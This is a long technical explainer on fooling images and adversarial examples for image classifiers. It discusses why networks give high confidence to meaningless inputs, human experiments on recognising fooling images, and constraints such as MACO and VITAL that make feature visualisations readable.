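### High confidence and high logits

A search for high confidence and a search for a high logit can favour different images. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and an image gives the target class a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0. The confidence in the target is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 999) ≈ 96%

A second image gives the target a logit of 20, but a similar class has 19 and the other 998 have 0. The confidence is now

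e²⁰ / (e²⁰ + e¹⁹ + 998) ≈ 73%

The second image has twice the target logit of the first but lower confidence, so a search for a high logit would select it, while a search for high confidence would select the first.

Simonyan and colleagues avoided maximising confidence because a search can raise it by lowering the logits of rival classes. The confidence in class c changes with a rival's logit S_k at a rate of −P_c · P_k. For the second image, this rate is about −0.2 for the similar class, compared with about +0.2 for the target's own logit. Lowering the rival's logit slightly therefore raises confidence about as much as raising the target's by the same amount. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' observation that evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class, not everything typical of it.

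| Images | What the search maximises |
|---|---|
| Evolved and gradient-based fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues | Confidence |
| SPOOF images of Gupta and colleagues | Confidence |
| Class pictures of Simonyan and colleagues | Logit |
| Visualisations of Inception-V1's class outputs by Geirhos and colleagues | Logit |
| SPOOK images of Gupta and colleagues | Cosine similarity to a target embedding |

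A fooling image's 99% confidence therefore doesn't show that its logit is higher than that of a visualisation, or even a photograph. Searching for a high logit also produces images that affect the network differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues observe that feature visualisations usually produce much larger activations than photographs do.

### Rubbish class examples

Random noise can sometimes get a high class score without any search. Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "rubbish class examples" for inputs that a person would put in none of a classifier's classes. They made 10,000 such inputs for MNIST by drawing every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a confidence above 50%. A network with a softmax output made errors on 98.35% of the inputs, with an average confidence of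 92.8% on those errors. Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, made errors on 59.8%, so the problem does not require a deep network.

The softmax makes the problem worse because its confidences must add up to one, so the network cannot give every digit a low probability. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave each digit a separate yes-or-no output, the error rate on noise fell from 98.35% to 68%. The softmax is only part of the cause, since the network still got most of the noise wrong without it.

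The errors were also spread very unevenly across classes. The softmax network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. To target a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to the noise. On CIFAR-10, this worked 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. They concluded that the evolutionary searches of 2014 were more elaborate than necessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. SPOOF later showed that a simple search also works on ImageNet.

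However, the MNIST figures probably exaggerate the problem for real images, because about two thirds of the values in such noise fall outside the 0 to 1 range of valid MNIST pixels. Hein and colleagues kept their noise within the valid range and smoothed it. On this noise, the highest confidence in any class averaged 46.3% for an ordinary MNIST network and 82.5% for a CIFAR-10 network. When they searched near each noise image for one with higher confidence, changing each value by up to 0.3, the average rose to 100% for both networks.

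### ReLU networks far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that high confidence is unavoidable far enough from the training data, for a large family of networks. The theorem covers networks whose logits are piecewise affine functions of the input. This includes networks made of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs and ordinary pooling. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within region l, the logits are

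f(x) = V_l x + a_l

where V_l has one row of weights for each class and a_l holds one constant for each class. The theorem assumes that no V_l has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Then for almost every input x there is some class k such that

P_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

Here αx is the input with all its values multiplied by α. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume.

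Increasing α moves the input along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it must eventually stay in one. From then on, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is that class's row of weights. The logit of the class with the largest v_k · x therefore increases faster than the others, and its lead over each of them grows at a steady rate. If that lead grows by 0.5 over each of 999 other classes for every unit of α, and we ignore the constants, it reaches 10 at α = 20, which gives a confidence of about 96%. At α = 40 the confidence is above 99.999%.

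The theorem guarantees high confidence for some class, but not for a class we choose. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues note, it doesn't directly apply to images, whose values have a fixed range.

For uniform noise and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1. Even with the scaled noise clipped back to the valid range, the network had more than 95% confidence for 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to their maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with scattered darker values. The network's confidence in such pictures is a weakness, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because a clipped image no longer lies on the line that the proof follows.

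Fooling does not depend on the theorem's conditions either. ViT-B/16 is not piecewise affine, because its attention layers multiply activations together, but Gupta and colleagues found it easier to fool with SPOOF than ResNet-50, which uses ReLUs.

Some classifiers do lose confidence far from their training data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms of the form exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), where x_l is a training image and γ is positive. Far from all the training images, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a confidence of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove this, and the RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested made no errors on the noise they gave it. But RBF networks generalise poorly because their units respond only near particular points. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper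 versions, those that resisted adversarial changes had high error rates even on the training set.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The second explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is above zero, which means it helps to predict the label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after someone changes each image, within a fixed limit, in the way that lowers y · f(x) most. A useful but non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, though a small change to the image can reverse its effect. Training for accuracy rewards such a feature just as it rewards one that people can see, such as ears.

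Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment to test whether networks use features of this kind. They took a training photograph, such as one of a dog, picked a class at random, say "cat", and altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat". They then stored it with the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

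The new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for chance. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes, the accuracies were 87.9% and 96.6%. If the small alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have done little better than chance, so they evidently contained patterns that also help to identify cats in real photographs.

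One objection is that the alterations might have added faint visible features of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. A second version of their experiment largely answers the objection by giving every image in a class the same new label, so that every dog was labelled "cat", for example. A network that relied on visible features would label real dogs as cats and score below chance. The network trained on these images still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

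*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the experiment to five sets of medical images and reaches the conclusion in its title. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs, which would mean they matter even without a deliberate attack.

This is a problem for anyone who interprets a network through pictures. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which favour human-friendly explanations can hide features the network uses. A constraint that makes a visualisation readable might therefore remove some of these features from it.

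### Which explanation fits fooling images

The relabelling experiment tested small changes to photographs, so its result doesn't necessarily apply to fooling images, which don't start from a photograph and have no limit on the size of the change. A feature's usefulness is an average over real photographs. A faint texture might reliably predict "cat" at the strengths found in photographs, but that doesn't show that it predicts "cat" in an image where a search has made it ten times as strong. Both explanations would then apply, because the texture would be predictive in photographs and the network's very high score for the stronger version would still be unjustified.

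Non-robust features do not fully explain even small adversarial changes, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights. They reasoned that the copies would share useful features but not quirks, and measured how much adversarial changes made for the first network affected the copies. A sizeable share of the weakest successful attacks hardly affected the copies, and Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs". Most stronger attacks did affect the copies.

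Adversarial changes can be designed not to transfer. In one experiment, about 86% of images with such changes went back to their original label after random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts. With ordinary adversarial changes, about 95% of the images kept the false label.

By these standards, CPPN images look more like shared features, since they often fooled a second copy of the network they were made for. SPOOK's dots look more like bugs, since they rarely transferred and usually failed after slight cropping. The blending test weakly supports the same view. But nobody has reported testing the dots on retrained copies of the same encoder, the comparison Crawford and colleagues used.

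A pattern can have predictive value even if it transfers poorly between networks. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) repeatedly removed the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence from CIFAR-10 images, until only 5% remained. Four people identified the class in 19.2% of a sample of these images. A ResNet18 classified the images whose pixels it had helped to select with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 reached only 25.8%. Yet when they trained new networks on 5% images, accuracy on similarly reduced test images was between 92% and 95%, and this worked even when a different architecture had selected the pixels.

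Carter and colleagues conclude that the remaining pixels contain real statistical signals. The high accuracies are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a network that had seen the whole image chose which pixels to keep, even in the test images, and its choice could reveal its answer. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on unaltered photographs. The control experiment, in which Carter and colleagues kept a random 5% of the pixels, provides better evidence. Networks trained on those images still reached 50% to 54% accuracy, so even scattered pixels contain a good deal of information about the class.

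Some evidence suggests that networks don't need the patterns in fooling images to classify photographs. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise and on images near it. When they searched around noise images for inputs that raised the network's confidence, the average confidence they reached fell from 100% to 11.2% with this training, while the error rate on photographs went from 8.87% to 8.44%. The AlexNet retrained against CPPN images also kept its accuracy. But either network could have learned to recognise artificial images as a group and still used the same patterns to classify photographs.

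*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the cause of high confidence on meaningless inputs as an open question. A more direct test would apply the relabelling idea to fooling images by training a new network only on them, labelled with their target classes, and testing it on photographs. Accuracy well above chance would show that the fooling images contain features of the classes, whether or not people can see them. If accuracy were at chance, that would count against this explanation, although the network might also fail because fooling images and photographs are so different. Running the test separately on CPPN images and on SPOOF's dots would show whether the same explanation fits both.

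## Testing whether people recognise the class in a fooling image

Nguyen and colleagues described their fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but they didn't test this on people. Later experiments tested whether people could recognise the class in a fooling image. They involved more than 2,000 people, and the results depended a good deal on how the experimenters asked the question.

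### Ways of asking

The strictest test is free naming, in which people look at an image and say what it shows. Someone guessing will almost never say "chain-link fence", so the chance level is close to zero. But people can notice something about an image without being able to name it. Free naming is also an unfair comparison with a classifier, which only has to pick from a fixed list.

A forced choice is closer to the classifier's task. People see the image with k labels, including the network's, and pick the one that fits best. Random guessing matches the network's label 1/k of the time, which is 50% for two labels, 2.1% for 48 and 0.1% for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Reading 1,000 labels for every image is impractical, so experimenters use shorter lists, and the result depends on which other labels they include. For example, a golden blob is easier to match to "bagel" when the alternative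 is "pinwheel" than when it is "pretzel".

To compare tests with different numbers of labels, suppose that a person recognises the class in a share r of the images and guesses blindly on the rest. Their accuracy is then

a = r + (1 − r)/k, so r = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 74% with two labels gives r = 48%. The formula assumes that people either recognise the class or know nothing about it.

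*Effects of meaningfulness on perception* (Samaha, Boutonnet and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the answer format matters. The study used Mooney images, which are pictures of familiar objects blurred and reduced to pure black and white. For the same 15 images, people gave the right name 11% of the time unaided, 40% when told the broad category, such as "musical instrument", and 52% when choosing among 15 names. Guessing explains little of the last figure, since correcting for it still gives r = 49%. The gap between formats may be somewhat exaggerated, because the study used images chosen for being hard to name.

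Something similar happens with sound. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) used garbled recordings of a kind that a speech-recognition program could understand but listeners in an earlier study had failed to transcribe. In five experiments with 100 people each, listeners could tell such recordings from the same recordings played backwards, and could complete familiar phrases and solve simple sums presented in this form. So when people can't say unprompted what a stimulus is, that is only weak evidence that they perceive nothing in it. However, these recordings began as real speech and the Mooney images began as pictures of real objects, whereas an image produced by a search that starts from noise may contain nothing to recognise.

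Telling people the class first can help them find its features, but it can also lead them to imagine features that aren't there. If an experimenter says "this is a baseball, can you see it?", a yes means little, because there is no chance level to compare it with. The experimenter could give some people a wrong label and see whether they say yes less often. Another option is to show one label with several fooling images and ask which image fits, so that guessing has a known success rate.

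### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of them, people were told that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and had to guess the labels. Five experiments used fooling images from the 2014 paper: 48 CPPN images, which have regular shapes, and eight images of coloured static.

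In the easiest version, people chose between AlexNet's label and the label of another image in the set. A harder version offered AlexNet's first and second choices. Two more versions offered all 48 labels, and in one of these people answered the question "What is this?" with no mention of the machine. For the static images, people saw a label with five photographs of the class and picked the best match from the eight images.

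Zhou and Firestone reported average agreement for the first version only. The other averages in the table come from a reanalysis of their data by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* The last column applies the formula above.

| Images and choice | People | Average agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, AlexNet's label or a random one | 185 | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
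| CPPN, AlexNet's first or second choice | 181 | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| CPPN, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 161 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| CPPN, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Static, eight images for one label | 167 | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |

People did better than chance in every task, and asking them to think like a machine made no difference. The other three experiments used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures. Agreement was above chance in those too, though for the digits it was only 16%, where chance was 11%.

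The first four rows use the same 48 images, but the corrected figure falls from 48% with two labels to 8% with 48 labels. If people had recognised the class in some images and guessed on the rest, the figure would have stayed about the same. Most people must have been working with partial information, such as a colour or a curve, which often let them reject a random label but seldom let them identify the right one.

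Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people recognised most of the images spontaneously, or could have named the classes without some idea of the options. They compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. People can make that distinction, but a classifier has to choose a label from its list either way.

### What the high percentages counted

The figures that Zhou and Firestone emphasised were much higher than these averages. With two labels, 98% of people agreed with AlexNet more often than chance, and with 48 labels 88% to 90% did. Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that with 48 images and 48 labels, two matches were enough to count as above chance, because guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count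 as above chance, because 26.4% would get two or more matches and 37.2% would get exactly one.

None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on as many as half of the images, and on average they agreed on fewer than five of the 48. Agreement varied greatly between images. One looks like a chain-link fence, and people usually labelled it correctly. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. AlexNet's label came ninth or tenth on average when Dujmović and colleagues ranked the labels by how often people chose them.

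Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published his comments on the submitted version. He replied that the two measures capture different things, just as the number of dieters who lost weight is different from how much weight they lost. Showing that nearly everyone loses some weight is enough to refute the claim that a diet is totally ineffective. He also thought the task with 48 labels was a poor guide to what people can see, since they often answered within a few seconds and can't have read the whole list. He quoted a message from Nguyen, who agreed that "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" might have been an overstatement.

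Firestone is right about the narrow claim that these images are not totally unrecognisable. People scored 88% where guessing would give 45%, and the averages that Dujmović and colleagues prefer support the same conclusion. But people and AlexNet gave the same answer for only one image in ten, and a reader who sees "90% of people agreed with the machine" could easily conclude that they usually did.

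### Closer labels and other images

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five new experiments with 200 people each. In one, people saw ten of the CPPN images, each with four labels. When the experimenters picked the three wrong labels at random from the original set, agreement was 49.8%. When they chose wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, just above the chance level of 25%. For example, AlexNet classified an image with a bright orange curve as "volcano", and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

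Firestone objected that people had picked the competing labels because they looked right, so it is no surprise that other people liked them. This is a fair point about the size of the drop, but the experiment still shows that an orange curve gives people little reason to prefer "volcano" to "table lamp", whereas AlexNet was over 99% confident in "volcano" with all 999 other classes available. That contrast arises partly because the search had looked for images that make AlexNet prefer one class to all the others, and nobody had searched for images that do the same to people.

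Another experiment compared fooling images for the same class. A separate group of 100 people chose the most and least representative of five CPPN images for each of ten classes. When the alternative labels were random, people agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. Agreement on one "penguin" image therefore doesn't show that people and the network represent penguins in the same way.

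Agreement also depended on the type of image. With ten labels, people agreed with the network on about 26% of the images made to fool an ImageNet classifier. For MNIST, their agreement was only slightly above chance on CPPN images and at chance on static.

The clearest negative result came from new images that resembled television static. Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified the image with more than 99% confidence. People saw three such images with a label and five photographs of the class, and had to pick the image that matched. They performed at chance overall, and no single image was matched significantly more often than chance. Firestone accepted this result, though he suspected that the relevant patterns were too fine for people to see.

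This seems to conflict with the 29% agreement that Zhou and Firestone found for static. But the eight images they used were examples that Nguyen and colleagues had chosen to display, from a search that rarely reached high confidence. Zhou and Firestone noticed that many of these images contain a small object-like patch, often near the centre. The gradient search produced static with no such patch that people could use, so static images differ in how much a person can see in them.

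Zhou and Firestone had also conjectured that fooling images will tend to resemble their class if the pattern is visible, survives changes such as rotation, and fools several networks that are about as accurate as people. To test whether images that fool several networks also tend to resemble their class, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 CPPN images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People chose the networks' label much more often than chance when the alternatives were random wrong labels, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competing labels. However, the way the researchers selected the images and labels made people less likely to agree with the networks. One researcher had removed images that plainly depicted the class, and the team had picked the competing labels using names that 20 other people had suggested for the images.

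Dujmović and colleagues conclude from these results that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. This goes further than their data, because ordinary networks often disagree with each other about fooling images too, as AlexNet and GoogLeNet did. The experiment with ten networks avoids this problem only by selecting images on which the networks agree. The evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that people can see something of the class in many CPPN images but seldom enough to identify it.

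### How well people agree with one another

People don't always agree among themselves, so 100% is the wrong standard for agreement between people and a network. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured how often people agree in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two classifiers to choose different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". All the classifiers had been trained on adversarial examples. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture. A person's choice matched the majority view of the other nine about 86% of the time.

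Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures made to target it. The four figures must average about 50%, because when one classifier labels a picture "lion" and the other labels it "race car", every human answer matches exactly one of them. The figures show only that people did not agree with any one classifier more than the others.

A fairer test used 17 classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues used pictures with object-like forms because a classifier's confident answer to a meaningless pattern reveals less about where its boundary between two classes lies. Their result therefore doesn't measure how recognisable fooling images are, but any such measure would be better if it included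 how often people agree with each other.

### Photographs degraded until people fail

Borji instead tested recognisability with heavily altered photographs that the network still labels correctly. Most of the evidence about whether people still recognise the object comes from other networks. The human data come from a pilot in which five people made 260 judgements of CIFAR-10 images. They could choose one of ten classes or "cannot tell", and nobody saw the same photograph at two levels of change, because that would have given away the answer.

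The size of a change is measured as a distance, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. People were right 85% of the time on unaltered photographs, 63% at a distance of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16, where they mostly answered "cannot tell". The network stayed at 100% throughout because the study kept only images that the network still classified correctly. The 8% figure comes from 12 judgements, but the drop is much too large to be an accident of the small sample.

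Any large change makes a photograph harder to recognise, so Borji also added random noise of exactly the same size to the same photographs. The stand-ins for people were a second network, VGG-11, and CLIP, which compared each image with the class names. At a distance of 8, the three sources gave these accuracies:

| Who or what classified the image | Altered photograph | Photograph with matched noise |
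|---|---|---|
| Five people | 37% | 44% |
| VGG-11 | 64% | 15% |
| CLIP | 66% | 17% |

For both stand-ins, random noise impaired recognition far more than the search did, and Borji concludes that the effect on CIFAR-10 is not a simple loss of signal. The human data don't support that contrast. People did slightly better with the noise at this distance and slightly worse at a distance of 5, and Borji notes that the pilot is too small to separate the two conditions. The stand-ins also make different mistakes from people, since they do badly on noisy images that people can recognise but correctly classify altered photographs that most people can't.

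The comparison reversed on ImageNet photographs. At a distance of 100, CLIP correctly classified 33% of the altered photographs and 61% of those with matched noise. There are no human data for these images, so whether people would show the same reversal is unknown. CLIP is a doubtful substitute for human judgement here, since simple searches can fool it too.

### What people see and what the network uses

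A statement such as "this image contains no features of its class" could mean that nobody can recognise the class in the image, that people recognise it only when told the label, or that the network's score comes from something other than what people see. Each meaning needs different evidence.

The new static made by Dujmović and colleagues comes closest to showing that nobody can find the class, because people failed even with the label and example photographs in front of them. The static may still contain predictive patterns that people can't see. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* how little people may recognise in an image that a network can classify. They altered noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph in a chosen layer of a network. When that layer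 was late in the network, people choosing among 16 classes scored close to the chance level of about 6%, even though the image contained everything the remaining layers needed to classify the photograph.

Many CPPN images belong in the middle category, where a label or a short list of labels helps people notice a relevant colour or shape. Viewers of class visualisations usually know the class before looking, so someone who sees stitching in a picture captioned "baseball" can't tell how much the caption contributed. Removing the caption and asking people to choose the class from a list that includes plausible wrong labels would separate the caption's effect from the picture's.

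Tests on people can't establish that the network uses the feature they see. Researchers have to change the feature and measure the score, as Nguyen and colleagues did by removing repeated elements from CPPN images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the related question of whether people would use such features to categorise things even if they could recognise them. People could see a fence in the chain-link fence image, but the experiments didn't test whether AlexNet's score depended on the pattern of the links or on some finer texture that people overlooked.

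## Choosing constraints that make a visualisation readable

How a fooling image looks to people depends a good deal on which images the search can easily produce, as the contrast between CPPN images and static shows. Feature visualisation exploits this by steering the search towards images that resemble photographs.

With a weight λ on the penalty for images unlike photographs, the search becomes

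x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Suppose that, for the same unit, speckle gives an activation of 40 and a penalty of 30, a blurry bell pepper gives 25 and 5, and a plain grey square gives 2 and 0. With λ = 0, the speckle has the highest total. With λ = 1, the bell pepper has the highest total, at 20 against 10 for the speckle. With λ = 5, the grey square has the highest total, because it still has 2 while the bell pepper has fallen to 0. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the unconstrained problem has too many solutions with high activations, and that the penalty helps to choose among them.

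### Smoothness, random shifts and frequencies

The noise in unconstrained images is mostly fine, high-contrast detail. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues trace part of it to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. However, they say they don't fully understand the cause.

Total variation penalises such detail directly. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

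TV(x) = Σ |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}|

If black is 0 and white is 1, a 224 × 224 image with a black left half and a white right half has a total variation of 224. A checkerboard of single pixels has a total variation of 99,904. Flovik visualised the "golf ball" feature using penalties on total variation and large pixel values, along with random transformations of the image. Blurring the image at every step works similarly to the total variation penalty, and both also suppress genuine fine detail, such as sharp edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves edges, partly avoids this.

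With random transformations, the search shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so it looks for an image whose activation is high on average over these versions. A single-pixel checkerboard that lines up with the network's filters stops activating them strongly when it moves by one pixel, whereas a picture of a dog's head hardly changes. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

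Olah and colleagues also changed how the search represents the image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones a few pixels wide. Photographs have most of their energy in the broad waves. Their search adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixel values, with a scaling that makes broad waves change faster than fine ones. They also separated the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

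This encoding rules out no image, and the same image still gives the highest activation. It changes the direction in which the search starts, and therefore which of many local maxima the search is likely to reach. Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the encoding only speeds up the search or also favours certain results. The images kept improving when the researchers allowed many more steps, which suggests that the search had not finished. But the encoding reduced fine patterns even when they switched off every other constraint.

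Random shifts, rotations and rescaling, frequency filtering and total variation are still in use. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies them to features inside image generators. Its search works on a compressed code that a decoder turns into an image, so it needs two more penalties to keep that code within the range the decoder can handle.

### Letting a second network draw the picture

A stronger constraint is to let the search produce only images that another network can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from the activations they cause in the sixth layer of CaffeNet. Its training rewarded images that were close to the original photograph, caused similar activations, and looked real to a network trained to spot fakes. To visualise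 a unit, the search adjusts the generator's input code y and leaves the pixels to the generator:

y* = argmax [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

The resulting pictures looked almost real, with sharp textures and whole objects, but the realism might have come from the generator, with the unit determining only the subject. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by keeping the same generator and training three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. For one network they cut the copied images into quarters and shuffled the pieces, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. The visualisations for altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while those for ordinary classes often showed coherent, sharp objects in natural colours.

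This is good evidence that layout, colour and sharpness in these pictures can come from the network under study. It is weaker evidence about where particular details come from. If a bird picture has a well-formed beak, the generator may have added it because that kind of head usually has a beak in its training photographs, whether or not the unit responds to beaks.

A generator can also hide what a unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues compared their pictures of CaffeNet's hidden units with earlier ones made using total variation and a starting image averaged from photographs. The two methods often gave similar pictures, but the generator did badly on the faces of people and animals. A unit that responds to faces might therefore yield a picture without a clear face only because the generator renders faces poorly. Picture quality also fell when they visualised GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with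 the generator made for CaffeNet.

### Fixing the frequency magnitudes

The encoding of Olah and colleagues works poorly on many newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that its pictures for a vision transformer had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. Their method, MACO, makes this impossible. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

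x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases and F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image. MACO fixes the magnitudes and varies only the phases because experiments show that people recognise objects mainly from phase. During the search, it also adds a little noise and feeds the network random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average.

MACO uses an average of photographs from all classes, which adds no information about any particular class. It guarantees a natural amount of fine detail but not a natural picture, because an image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like clouds. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to picture groups of neurons behind a prediction, therefore overstates what the method does when it describes it as keeping the image within the distribution of natural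 images.

Fel and colleagues measured how much the constraints that make a visualisation readable reduce its activation. On the FlexiViT transformer, MACO's images reached an average logit of about 5. Removing the random crops raised it to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7. These changes also moved the images further from photographs of the class, as measured by the network's intermediate activations. The older frequency encoding showed the same trade-off, with a logit of 3.2 with random transformations and 12.4 without them. A readable visualisation is therefore a strongly exciting image among those the constraint favours, rather than the image that excites the output most.

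Six other classifiers gave MACO's pictures the intended label 48% to 97% of the time, depending on the classifiers, compared with 20% to 64% for the older encoding. This suggests that MACO's pictures contain features many networks share, unlike the dots of SPOOK. But Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well. If a network relies on something unnatural, an informative picture may have to look unnatural too.

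### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) look for an image whose activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. They call this feature distribution matching. For a class output, the references are 50 randomly chosen training photographs of that class.

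Suppose one channel has a map with four positions, and two reference photographs give it the values 0, 0, 1, 5 and 0, 2, 3, 7, sorted from lowest to highest. VITAL averages the sorted lists entry by entry, which gives 0, 1, 2, 6. It then sorts the new image's values for that channel and computes their mean squared difference from this average. An image that repeats the pattern that most activates the channel everywhere might give 6, 6, 6, 6, for a loss of (36 + 25 + 16 + 0)/4, or 19.25. VITAL therefore penalises an image that ordinary activation maximisation would reward. An image with the values 2, 0, 6, 1 has a loss of zero because its sorted values match the average.

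VITAL adds up this loss over all channels in several layers and changes the pixels to reduce it. It also shifts the image randomly at each step and can add small penalties on total variation and large pixel values. Because sorting discards where in the map each value occurred, the loss within a layer doesn't directly determine how parts are arranged. That may be why VITAL has trouble with complex scenes and objects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners. Görgün and colleagues attribute missing local detail and unrealistic structure, for instance in a picture of a Persian cat, to the matching loss.

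Hidden units have no class to supply the references, so VITAL cuts the training photographs into patches and uses the 50 patches, each from a different photograph, that activate the unit most. These patches can also contain things the unit doesn't respond to. If a unit responds to beaks and the patches also contain grass, matching all the activations would put grass in the picture.

Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the unit. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the unit and works backwards, dividing its activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it. VITAL then matches the distributions of activation times relevance, so a channel that responds strongly to grass but contributes little to the beak unit hardly counts.

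They normally leave this weighting out for class outputs. When they included it for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture lost much of the mushroom and showed mainly the cap. They describe a trade-off between making pictures easy for people to interpret and keeping them faithful to the network's reasoning. So the standard class pictures may show parts of the object that matter little to the network's decision.

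The comparisons below use ImageNet class pictures. The two columns give the share of pictures that the network under study assigned to the right class and the share for which CLIP chose the right class name. DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the logit and matches feature statistics, doesn't work on transformers.

| Network and images | Network under study | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, frequency encoding | 21.3% | 6.7% |
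| ResNet-50, MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| ResNet-50, DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50, VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-50, real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| ViT-L/16, frequency encoding | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L/16, MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| ViT-L/16, VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L/16, real photographs | – | 64.8% |

CLIP recognises VITAL's pictures about as often as real photographs. In the same comparison, the network for which MACO made its pictures recognised only 29.4% of them. But in tests by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers correctly labelled 82% to 97% of the pictures MACO made for a different version of ResNet-50. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, so some of VITAL's lead may be due to the settings.

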